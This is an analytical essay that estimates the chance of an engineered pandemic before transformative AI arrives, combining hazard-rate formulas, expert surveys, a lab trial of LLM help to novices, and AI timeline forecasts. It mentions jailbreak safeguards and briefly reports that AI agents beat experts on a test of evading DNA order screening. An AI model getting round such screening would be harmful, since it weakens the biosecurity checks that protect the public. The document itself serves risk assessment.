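# Engineered pandemic risk before transformative AI: how the total depends on AI timelines

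## What does it mean to treat engineered pandemics as a yearly hazard?

An engineered pandemic is one caused by a pathogen that people deliberately modified or built, whether they released it on purpose or by accident. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. (*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) quotes a common definition that also allows comparison with the agricultural revolution.) Forecasters disagree by decades about when such AI will arrive.

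Suppose that transformative AI will either remove the danger of engineered pandemics or change it so much that today's estimates no longer apply. The pre-AI risk is then the risk that accumulates between now and when transformative AI arrives. The later it arrives, the more years there are in which an engineered pandemic could happen first, so the total risk depends on AI timelines even if nothing in biology changes.

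Putting numbers on this requires a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. This condition makes the hazard rate different from the overall chance that the event happens in a given year. For example, few people die at the age of 100, but only because few people reach it, and the hazard rate for those who do is very high. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard. The exposure window is the period from now until transformative AI arrives, during which the pre-AI pandemic hazard applies.

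### The formula

If the hazard rate stays at a constant h for T years, the probability of at least one event in that time is

P = 1 − e^(−hT)

where e is about 2.718 and hT is the cumulative hazard.

Yearly risks do not simply add, and an extreme case shows why. If the yearly chance is 50%, two years cannot bring it to 100%. The first year passes safely half the time, and the second passes safely in half of those cases, so the chance of at least one event is 75%. What one multiplies is the chance of getting through. At a yearly chance of 1.5%, the chance of getting through 24 years is 0.985 multiplied by itself 24 times, or about 70%, which leaves about 30% for the event. The exponential in the formula does the same multiplication with each year cut into ever thinner slices. (Strictly, a yearly probability and a continuous rate differ a little, but here the choice only moves the answer between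 30.4% and 30.2%.)

The example used throughout combines two annual rates for a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people with two waits for transformative AI, 6 years and 24 years, counted from December 2026. The lower rate, 0.3%, is the median expert's baseline in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The higher rate, 1.5%, is the median expert's estimate in the same paper if AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The results are arithmetic on assumed inputs, not forecasts.

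| Annual rate | Wait | Cumulative hazard (hT) | Chance of at least one event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 6 years | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| 0.3% | 24 years | 0.072 | 6.9% |
| 1.5% | 6 years | 0.09 | 8.6% |
| 1.5% | 24 years | 0.36 | 30% |

Adding up the yearly hazards overstates the total risk because it ignores the chance that the event has already happened. The error is roughly half the square of the cumulative hazard. It is negligible in the top row of the table, where the cumulative hazard is 0.018, but reaches about six percentage points in the bottom row (36% by addition against 30%). At 1.5% a year, the chance that the event has happened before the 24th year begins is about 29%, so the 24th year raises the total by only about 1.05 points.

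The 36% is still useful, because an epidemic with 100,000 deaths can happen more than once. If the rate stayed the same after the first one, 0.36 would be the expected number of such epidemics over the 24 years, which is the better figure for estimating deaths. This way of counting would not make sense for human extinction, which can only happen once.

The probability in the bottom row is about 17 times that in the top row. This comes from a fivefold difference in the rate and a fourfold difference in the wait, so in this example a dispute about AI timelines matters nearly as much as a dispute about biology.

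In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply the same mathematics to existential catastrophe, a far more extreme event that they define as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They let the hazard rate vary over time. The cumulative hazard is the area under the hazard rate curve, and the probability of survival is e raised to minus that area. If the rate is constant, the area is a rectangle with height h and width T.

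If an event has a fixed yearly chance above zero and the hazard never ends, it will eventually happen, however small the chance. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough that the total hazard, added up over all future years, is finite. The pandemic model counts the hazard only until transformative AI arrives, so everything it implies about timelines follows from the arrival date one chooses.

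### State risk and step risk

Counting a danger by the year suits some dangers better than others. A state risk comes from being in a particular situation and accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving from one situation to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike. Unless someone deflects the asteroids, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one does by 2029. The danger from a step risk begins when the transition begins, and its total does not in general depend on how long the transition takes.

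*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a medical comparison to distinguish a risk that accumulates over time from one that is faced once. A patient with severe heart disease has a small risk of dying on any given day, while bypass surgery carries a much larger, one-time risk of death. Waiting another month adds to the patient's total risk from the disease but doesn't change the risk from surgery, unless a better surgeon becomes available in the meantime.

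Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this difference mathematically by asking how faster technological progress changes the total risk. If the hazard rate depends on the level of technology a society has reached, a society that advances faster spends fewer years at each dangerous level and accumulates less risk. The hazard could instead come from developing each new technology, like drawing balls from an urn that may contain a destructive one. If the danger of each draw does not depend on how many draws take place at once, speed makes no difference to the total, and only giving up further draws would reduce it.

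Engineered pandemics are hard to classify as either a state risk or a step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention a widespread ability to engineer pathogens as a feature of a technology level, which makes it a state risk. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* instead classes natural pandemics as state risks and engineered ones as step risks.

Both views are partly right. Once people can modify pathogens, every year brings more laboratory work from which something might escape and another chance that someone with the skill will decide to misuse it, as with a state risk. But the size of the yearly risk depends on whether technology has passed certain thresholds in how many people can do the work and how much expert help they need. In the running illustration, for example, the higher rate applies only if AI reaches a certain level of skill in virology.

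Passing such a threshold in biotechnology raises the yearly hazard, which stays higher until society's defences improve. This differs from surgery, where a patient who survives is past the danger. The same technological advance may also improve defences, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a technology level can include better detection of new diseases and better vaccines. The hazard over time is probably best pictured as a staircase, where the height of each step is the yearly rate and the area beneath it is the cumulative hazard over the years spent at that level.

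The EA Forum entry notes that a state risk creates a presumption in favour of leaving the dangerous situation quickly, while a step risk creates no presumption for or against delay. It also associates state risks with nature and step risks with human activity. Engineered pandemics fit that rule poorly because they are entirely human in origin, yet every year of waiting adds risk. If the yearly risk rises in steps, a longer wait is also more likely to include another increase. The constant-rate formula accounts for the risk in each year but not for these increases.

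### The four inputs

The model's four inputs are the current hazard rate, how that rate changes over time, the date transformative AI arrives, and the hazard that remains afterwards. For convenience, the simplest version uses a single number for the current rate, holds it constant, assumes a single arrival date, and sets the remaining hazard to zero, though each of these assumptions leaves something out.

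A single rate combines accidents with attacks and counts every event above the severity threshold (the minimum number of deaths for an event to count) equally. An epidemic that kills 150,000 people counts the same as one that kills a tenth of humanity. The formula also leaves out any effect of one year's events on the next year's chances. A large human-caused epidemic would presumably change how governments regulate laboratories, and it might show would-be imitators what is possible.

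The yearly rate is harder to estimate for engineered pandemics than for natural extinction risks, which have a very long record. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on past natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species, that the yearly hazard from natural risks is below one in 870,000. Engineered pathogens have no comparable record, so their rate has to come largely from judgement and is uncertain. That uncertainty slightly changes the arithmetic. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.3% or 1.5% a year. The probability over 24 years is then the average of 6.9% and 30.2%, or 18.6%. Averaging the rates first, to 0.9%, gives 19.4%, which is too high. The gap widens as the candidate rates move apart. Each year without an event is also weak evidence for the lower rate, so someone unsure between the two should lower their estimate slightly after each one,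 even if the underlying danger stays the same.

Holding the rate constant over time is harder to defend. The forum essay *Stable and Unstable Risks* separates risks whose likelihood stays about the same from year to year, such as asteroid impacts on a simple view, from risks whose likelihood fluctuates, often sharply. Engineered pandemics look much more like the second kind. Bostrom expects the background level of existential risk to increase as powerful technologies other than AI emerge. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a path on which the hazard rises and later falls, because a richer society becomes willing to give up more consumption for safety. A constant rate may be a tolerable approximation over 6 years, but it is only a placeholder over 24.

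Assuming a single arrival date for transformative AI is a simplification in two ways. First, nobody knows the date, so a careful forecaster uses a timeline distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible date. Second, there may be no single date. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence might come about through a continuous and distributed process of advances and deployments, with no specific moment of launch. He models a discrete launch because it makes the structure easier to see, and he expects his structural points to carry over to messier cases. That is less reassuring for pandemics, because the tools that help an attacker and the tools that protect everyone else could arrive at different points in the process.

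The formula also leaves out the connection between the yearly rate and the date of transformative AI. The 1.5% rate assumes AI that performs as well as leading virologists on a demanding test. Applying it for 24 years assumes that AI reaches that level at the start of the period but doesn't transform the world until the end. The 30% in the table applies to that future, which is possible but rather specific. For someone who thinks AI with such skills is a sign of transformative AI within a few years, the 8.6% is more relevant.

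Setting the hazard to zero after arrival is the strongest of the four simplifications. In Bostrom's model, which concerns a person's risk of death from all causes, the yearly hazard drops to a much lower value after a successful launch but stays above zero. He does list countering new bioweapons among the things that aligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligence that acts as people intend, could do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, includes scenarios in which transformative AI does nothing to reduce existential risks and faster economic growth raises the extinction hazard. In one version the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth raises it by a steady amount each year. That relationship is an assumption about extinction in general and tells us little about pathogens, but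 it shows that setting the hazard to zero is a modelling choice. The yearly pandemic hazard that remains after AI arrives is the residual hazard. Leaving it out turns P into the chance of a pandemic before transformative AI, which may be considerably smaller than the chance of one ever happening.

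## How large is the annual hazard now?

No engineered pandemic has been confirmed, so researchers estimate the current hazard rate either by asking people for a number or by multiplying several narrower judgements. The central estimates are between 0.1% and 0.3% a year for conditions close to today's, and between 0.6% and 1.5% a year if AI gives many more people the skills to make a dangerous virus.

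### The survey behind the two rates

Both rates in the running example come from one survey. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. Each participant estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios about what large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) might be able to do by early 2026.

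The 1.5% rate applies to the virology-test scenario. Some other capabilities raised the median expert's estimate by about as much, and the superforecasters' answers were similar.

The question asks about 2028, so the 0.3% should already include whatever AI progress the experts expected by then. Using it as the rate for December 2026 may therefore slightly overstate the present danger. The question also covers every human-caused epidemic, including those that are not engineered pandemics, such as one caused by an unmodified virus that escaped from a laboratory freezer.

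The experts thought that safeguards could undo most of the increase. In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies adopted protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. If those rates held for 24 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 26% without the safeguards and 9% with them.

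Only parts of that package exist. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025, and the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. But the experts' scenario also required the leading models to be proprietary and the major economies to make screening compulsory. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that most specialised AI tools for biological design are open-source and lack guardrails. Screening may also be less of an obstacle than the experts assumed, since the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert on a test of evading it. The 0.4% is therefore better read as a target than as an estimate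 of the current annual hazard.

### Does the higher rate already apply?

AI met the condition for the 1.5% rate soon after the survey closed. In April 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the survey's participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, their answers imply that the 1.5% rate has applied since spring 2025.

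SecureBio's test consists of difficult questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they answered, according to the Hindustan Times, while the latest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61%. The newspaper reports that the test has 322 questions, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent AI model, reports 279. o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties, according to a post by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

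But there are good reasons not to take the survey literally. A conditional forecast is an estimate of what one should believe after learning only that the condition holds. An expert who thought this level of skill was years away would probably have treated its early arrival as a sign that AI was improving quickly at everything, including practical help in a laboratory. If AI passed because the test was easier for it than the experts had assumed, the result is weaker evidence of danger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

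The best evidence on whether that knowledge helps people in practice comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) achieved.

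This result is surprising given the test scores, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result, as Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. At the actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

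Other measures favoured AI. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely for novices using those models.

Why the models helped so little matters for the hazard rate. If the obstacle was manual skill that people can only learn by practice, better chatbots may not change much, but if it was bad advice from the models, it will shrink as they improve. Hong and colleagues found some support for the manual skill explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check.

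Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found more support for bad advice as the explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and the think tank RAND, they reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks, which began with planning done entirely on a computer. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group got the planning right and 12 of them finished the task. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual part was up to 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better.

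The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. But the reanalysis makes the trial a weaker guide to current models than its publication date suggests. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. One of the trial's senior authors proposes, in the post for METR, running such trials about twice a year. The original trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models appeared while it was under way.

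Studies of computer-based work suggest a larger effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2026 study in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. Yet the novices with AI help scored only 28% on the virology test, far below what recent models score alone, so people seem to get much less from the models than they could. The same review suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. A trial of complete beginners could therefore miss the people who benefit most.

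### How forecasters reacted to the trial

To measure how much the trial should change an estimate of the hazard, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before seeing them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off despite knowing the laboratory work well, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 16%.

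The same people estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median was again 0.3%. Three months later, after learning the trial's results, 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

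Respondents disagreed widely around these medians. In the first round, a quarter gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. If those rates held for 24 years, the chance of at least one event would be about 0.1% at the lower rate and 21% at the higher one. The gap narrowed in the second round, after respondents had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts, though some of the narrowing may come from people moving towards the group.

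The average, rather than the median, is the right number for someone who wants an expected rate and gives each forecaster equal weight. A few high answers can pull the average well above the median. In the first round, the quartiles alone imply an average of at least about 0.33%, even if nobody in the top quarter answered more than 1%.

Parry and colleagues then asked what results from a future trial would raise forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk. If a quarter of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with only 5% without it, the median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% from the earlier survey's scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The two groups of forecasters seem to have had similar views on how novice ability affects risk, and by either group's estimates, a rate near 1.5% would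 apply to a world where AI makes laboratory success common among novices.

The evidence from mid-2025 does not fit that scenario. The second survey also began after the virology test result was public, and its median was still 0.3%. For December 2026, an annual rate of 0.2% to 0.3% is a more defensible starting point than 1.5%. Better models since then are a reason to raise the estimate and better safeguards a reason to lower it, but nobody has measured the size of either effect in a laboratory. Using 0.2% instead of 0.3% lowers the 24-year figure in the running example from 6.9% to 4.7%.

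### Building the rate from its parts

Readers can't tell from a survey answer which assumption produced it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the rate into parts for one kind of event, an epidemic that one to five attackers cause with an engineered virus. He was also a senior author on the laboratory trial.

Righetti divides people by their training, from doctorates in laboratory biology to no scientific background. For each group he estimates the number of people, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the effect of law enforcement and other defences, and the share who would try in a given year. He combines these into an expected number of viable attacks a year, then multiplies that by the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, which he puts at about 20%. Finally, he multiplies the resulting probability of an epidemic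 by the number of deaths it would cause to get expected deaths.

His baseline is 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Dividing the baseline by the 20% gives roughly one viable attack every 130 years, and most such attacks would fizzle out.

The estimate rises to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%, if AI enables an additional 10% of people with science degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and helps produce attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory. The number of people able to engineer a virus would then rise elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly risk would rise only about sevenfold, mostly because people outside laboratory biology are assumed to be less likely to try. Righetti assumes that about 0.3 in a million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try in a given year, compared with 0.06 in a million or fewer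 in the other groups, even with AI.

The assumption about motive is probably the hardest to check, since it concerns people who have almost never acted. Transformer, for example, asks whether the average American mass shooter, who has no particular expertise, would use a bioweapon instead of bullets if he had the chance. Doubling the share of people who would try doubles the hazard, and testing AI models can't show whether the assumed share is right.

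The laboratory trial provides evidence on the first of Righetti's thresholds. A rough calculation from its success counts gives a 95% range for AI's effect on the success rate, from a decrease of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 7. An increase of 10 points therefore looks unlikely for those models and participants, especially as making influenza would be harder than the trial's tasks. The trial did not test attack planning.

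Two versions of Righetti's results are in circulation. In the full report, 0.15% and 1.0% are his estimates, while 0.1% and 0.6% are the medians from 11 reviewers (six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters). The abstract of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* on the website of its publisher, GovAI, gives 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's conclusion. It also gives different figures for deaths and damage, so it probably summarises another draft. Neither version has a date that shows which came later. The full report is safer to cite because it gives the inputs behind its numbers and separates Righetti's estimates from the reviewers'.

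| Source | Event | Yearly rate | Yearly rate with greater AI capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, median respondent | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% before the trial results, 0.2% after | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| Righetti, own estimate | Epidemic from a lone attacker or very small group, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% |
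| Righetti, median reviewer | Same as above | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The numbers in the table are close together, but they measure different things. Righetti leaves out accidents, governments and larger terrorist groups, so his figure covers only part of the total that the surveys asked about. The estimates are also not independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute ran both surveys and helped Righetti with his estimate, and he used survey data to set some of his inputs. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if separate teams had reached similar numbers using separate methods.

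### How the rate depends on severity

Each rate in the table applies to a particular severity threshold, and raising the threshold can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged. How fast the rate falls depends on how deaths would vary from one epidemic to another.

Righetti's inputs give a rough sense of how the annual rate depends on the death threshold. He estimates that a successful attack would kill 2.5 million people, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. If that range describes how outcomes would vary, about 95% of successful attacks would kill more than 100,000 people and about 5% would kill more than 10 million. His baseline of 0.15% a year for over 10,000 deaths then becomes about 0.14% for over 100,000 and 0.0075%, a twentieth of the baseline, for over 10 million.

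Ten million deaths is only about one person in 800. A threshold of 1% of humanity means about 82 million deaths, which is beyond the range Righetti considers likely, so his inputs are almost no help in estimating how often an epidemic would kill that many people.

An epidemic can kill 100,000 people in a single region before governments contain it, but to cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach almost everyone, including people in remote places and people deliberately isolating themselves, and kill even those with unusual resistance. The extinction rate is the 100,000-death rate multiplied by the share of such epidemics that would end in extinction. If the 100,000-death rate is 0.3% a year, a share of one in ten gives an extinction rate of 0.03% a year, and a share of one in 10,000 gives 0.00003%. No survey of 100,000-death epidemics can show which share is right. *What do XPT results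 tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 participants about catastrophe and extinction separately.

The link between the two rates can still be used to check whether estimates are consistent. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, a post on the EA Forum, Ajeya (2025) puts the existential risk from biology at roughly 1% to 3%. She says this estimate accounts for short AI timelines and relies largely on a colleague, Andrew Snyder-Beattie. If the exposure window is 6 years, a hazard of 0.3% a year gives only a 1.8% chance of any human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. More than half of such epidemics would have to be existential to produce a 1% existential risk, and a 3% risk would be impossible. At 1.5% a year, 12% to 35% of them would have to be existential to produce a risk of 1% to 3%. Anyone who accepts Ajeya's range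 must therefore expect a much higher hazard than the median forecaster does, expect a large share of these epidemics to be existential, or be counting years after advanced AI arrives.

The philosopher David Thorstad replied to Ajeya that there is little evidence for existential risk from biological causes. He said he had found it very hard to get anyone to tell him what they were worried about, and that the answers he did get were not very plausible. Snyder-Beattie responded that he considers mirror life an existential risk if the world is unprepared for it. Mirror life means hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Immune systems might fail to recognise such organisms.

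This reply answers part of the objection by identifying a specific danger. That danger is quite unlike a worse version of influenza, which is another reason not to estimate an extinction rate by scaling up from smaller epidemics. But the reply gives no probability that anyone will create such an organism, that it will spread, or that defences will fail. The risk also depends on what people do in the meantime, since Snyder-Beattie makes it conditional on the world being unprepared.

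Thorstad makes a longer case in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), which examines the philosopher Toby Ord's views on biological risk. It opens with Ord's argument that as biotechnology spreads, the number of people who can use it grows by a factor of thousands or millions, making it more likely that one of them wants to cause a worldwide catastrophe. This is a reason to expect more attempts, but a high extinction rate also requires an available pathogen that could kill everyone, and the argument doesn't show that one exists.

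Thorstad is right that no one has the evidence to state an extinction rate precisely. But the lack of evidence doesn't make the rate negligible, because a technology has no record before it exists, whether it will turn out to be safe or dangerous. His objection is also much weaker against the 100,000-death rate, since epidemics of that size have occurred many times and only the human cause would be new.

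### What history can and cannot bound

People have been able to modify genes for about 50 years. Suppose that no engineered pandemic has happened in that time. At a constant hazard rate h, the chance of 50 years without one is e^(−50h), which falls to 5% when h is about 6% a year. The absence of an engineered pandemic is therefore fairly strong evidence against rates above 6%, but only weak evidence between the two rates in the running example. The chance of 50 years without one is 86% at 0.3% a year and 47% at 1.5%, so the evidence favours the lower rate by less than two to one. Ruling out 1.5% to the same standard would take about 200 years without an engineered pandemic.

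The historical count may not be zero for the broader category of human-caused epidemics. Righetti lists the 1977 Russian flu as a possible accidental release. Counting it gives a simple estimate of one event in 50 years, or 2% a year, with a 95% range from about 0.05% to 11%. Including this one disputed case can move the historical estimate from below the survey medians to well above them.

These calculations also assume that conditions stayed the same over the past 50 years. For most of that time, far fewer people could engineer a virus and none had help from AI, so the record is better evidence about the past hazard than the present one. History is more useful for estimating the individual parts of a model, namely how often laboratory leaks and bioterrorism attempts occur and how often either could start an epidemic. This approach makes more use of the record than counting pandemics does.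 Laboratory leaks are not uncommon, according to a *BMJ* article listed by Homeland Security Newswire, while Righetti notes that bioterrorism attempts have been very rare.

The next few years will not settle the annual rate either. If the true rate is 0.3%, the chance that 2028 passes without such an epidemic is 99.7%, and if it is 1.5%, the chance is 98.5%. A forecaster whose estimate is wrong by a factor of five will therefore most likely see no epidemic, as they expected.

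## How does the total risk depend on when transformative AI arrives?

The total risk depends on how likely each possible arrival date is, and the late dates usually contribute most of it. A forecast with a median of 2030 can therefore imply two or three times as much pandemic risk as certainty that transformative AI will arrive in 2030.

### Averaging over arrival dates

With a timeline distribution in place of a single wait, one works out 1 − e^(−hT) for each possible wait T, multiplies it by the probability of that wait, and adds up the results. A count year by year gives the same total and makes the process easier to see. A pandemic can come first in a given year only if neither event has happened yet, so each year contributes

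(hazard) × (chance of no pandemic yet) × (chance of no transformative AI yet)

Suppose the pandemic hazard is 0.3% a year and transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it. The first year contributes 0.3% to the total risk. The chance that neither event has happened by the start of the second year is 0.997 × 0.9, or about 0.897, so the second year contributes 0.269%. The third contributes 0.242%, and the contributions keep shrinking until the total settles at 2.9%. Statisticians call two such events competing risks, because AI can arrive and end the period being counted before a pandemic occurs.

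In continuous time, the sum becomes an integral from now (t = 0) onwards:

P = ∫ h e^(−ht) S(t) dt

Here S(t) is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by time t. If AI arrives at a constant yearly rate λ, then S(t) is e^(−λt), and the integral has a simple answer:

P = h / (h + λ)

The chance that the pandemic comes first is its share of the combined rate, h / (h + λ). In the example, that is 0.3 out of 10.3, or 2.9%. Because λ is so much larger than h, doubling λ to 20% a year roughly halves the risk, to 1.5%.

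A constant λ is convenient but odd as a belief about AI. It implies that after ten years without transformative AI, the chance of it arriving in the next year would be the same as it is now. It also gives late dates a lot of weight, which makes the mean wait, 1/λ, longer than the median. The median is about 69% of the mean, so a median of 24 years implies a mean of about 35. At a pandemic hazard of 0.3% a year, the total risk is then 9.4%, compared with 6.9% for a wait of exactly 24 years.

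### Why a median date misleads

Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to a 4-year wait and a 40% chance to a 40-year wait. The median wait is 4 years, so using only the median at 0.3% a year gives a risk of 1.2%. A 40-year wait carries a risk of 11.3%. Weighting each risk by its probability gives 0.7% from the short wait and 4.5% from the long one, for a total of about 5.2%. The long wait contributes about 86% of the total risk, although it is less likely.

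Using the median gives the wrong risk because the median doesn't depend on how far away the later arrival dates are. If the long branch were 80 years instead of 40, the median would still be 4 years, but the risk would be about 9.2%.

The mean wait does much better. In the original example it is 18.4 years, which gives a risk of 5.4% against the correct 5.2%. It comes close because the risk grows almost in proportion to the wait when the cumulative hazard is small, so averaging the waits is nearly the same as averaging the risks. It slightly overstates the risk because it treats the extra years in the long branch as if they counted in full, although later years add less. The overstatement is roughly half the square of the hazard rate multiplied by the variance of the wait. At 1.5% a year it is more noticeable, with 24.1% from the mean against a correct figure of 21.5%. (A hazard that rises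 over time can reverse the direction of the error.)

If the rate is constant, the expected number of epidemics before transformative AI arrives is exactly the rate multiplied by the mean wait. In the example, a rate of 0.3% a year gives 0.055.

Small changes in confidence about late dates therefore matter a great deal. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which models AI timelines, thought his model was too confident that a milestone in automated coding would arrive by January 2035. He lowered the probability from nearly 90% to 80%. His median stayed before 2030, but the probability of a wait beyond January 2035 nearly doubled. The same correction to a forecast of transformative AI would nearly double the part of the pandemic risk that comes from those late dates.

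### What the current forecasts date

Counted from December 2026, the 6-year wait in the running example ends near October 2032, which was the median forecast for the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2026. The 24-year wait ends in 2050, the median year of an expert panel. Some forecasts have changed considerably since summer 2026, and none of the well-known ones is specifically about transformative AI.

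In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, and the middle half of the distribution ran from November 2027 to December 2041. By late October 2026, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The early end hardly moved, but the late end moved about five years earlier, which matters more for pandemic risk.

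The question asks for a single system that meets a list of conditions. According to the rules quoted in the prediction market Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, one condition is a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges who know the test's purpose question the system through text, images and audio. Another condition concerns robotics. A system could meet all the conditions in a demonstration and still leave the world largely unchanged for some time. On a related question, 35 Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 7.4% for the world's yearly economic growth five years after such AI exists. That is more than double the recent rate, so they expect a large change, but not one that is complete when the system is announced.

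The earliest milestone that the AI Futures Project forecasts is the automated coder, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is not transformative AI, because it could write all of a company's software and still be unable to choose good research questions, let alone run a hospital or a vaccine programme. Progress from there could be fast, because the coder would help to build its successors, but nobody knows how fast. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead set no upper limit on the time from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the rest, he capped it at two, five or ten years.

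The group's newest forecast covers later milestones and predicts much faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That milestone is the closest to transformative AI, though it describes AI's abilities rather than its effects on the world.

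Lifland and colleagues' main reason for the change is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR's staff attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by about 1.7 times. Even the fastest version of their model, run less than three months earlier, gave less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November 2026.

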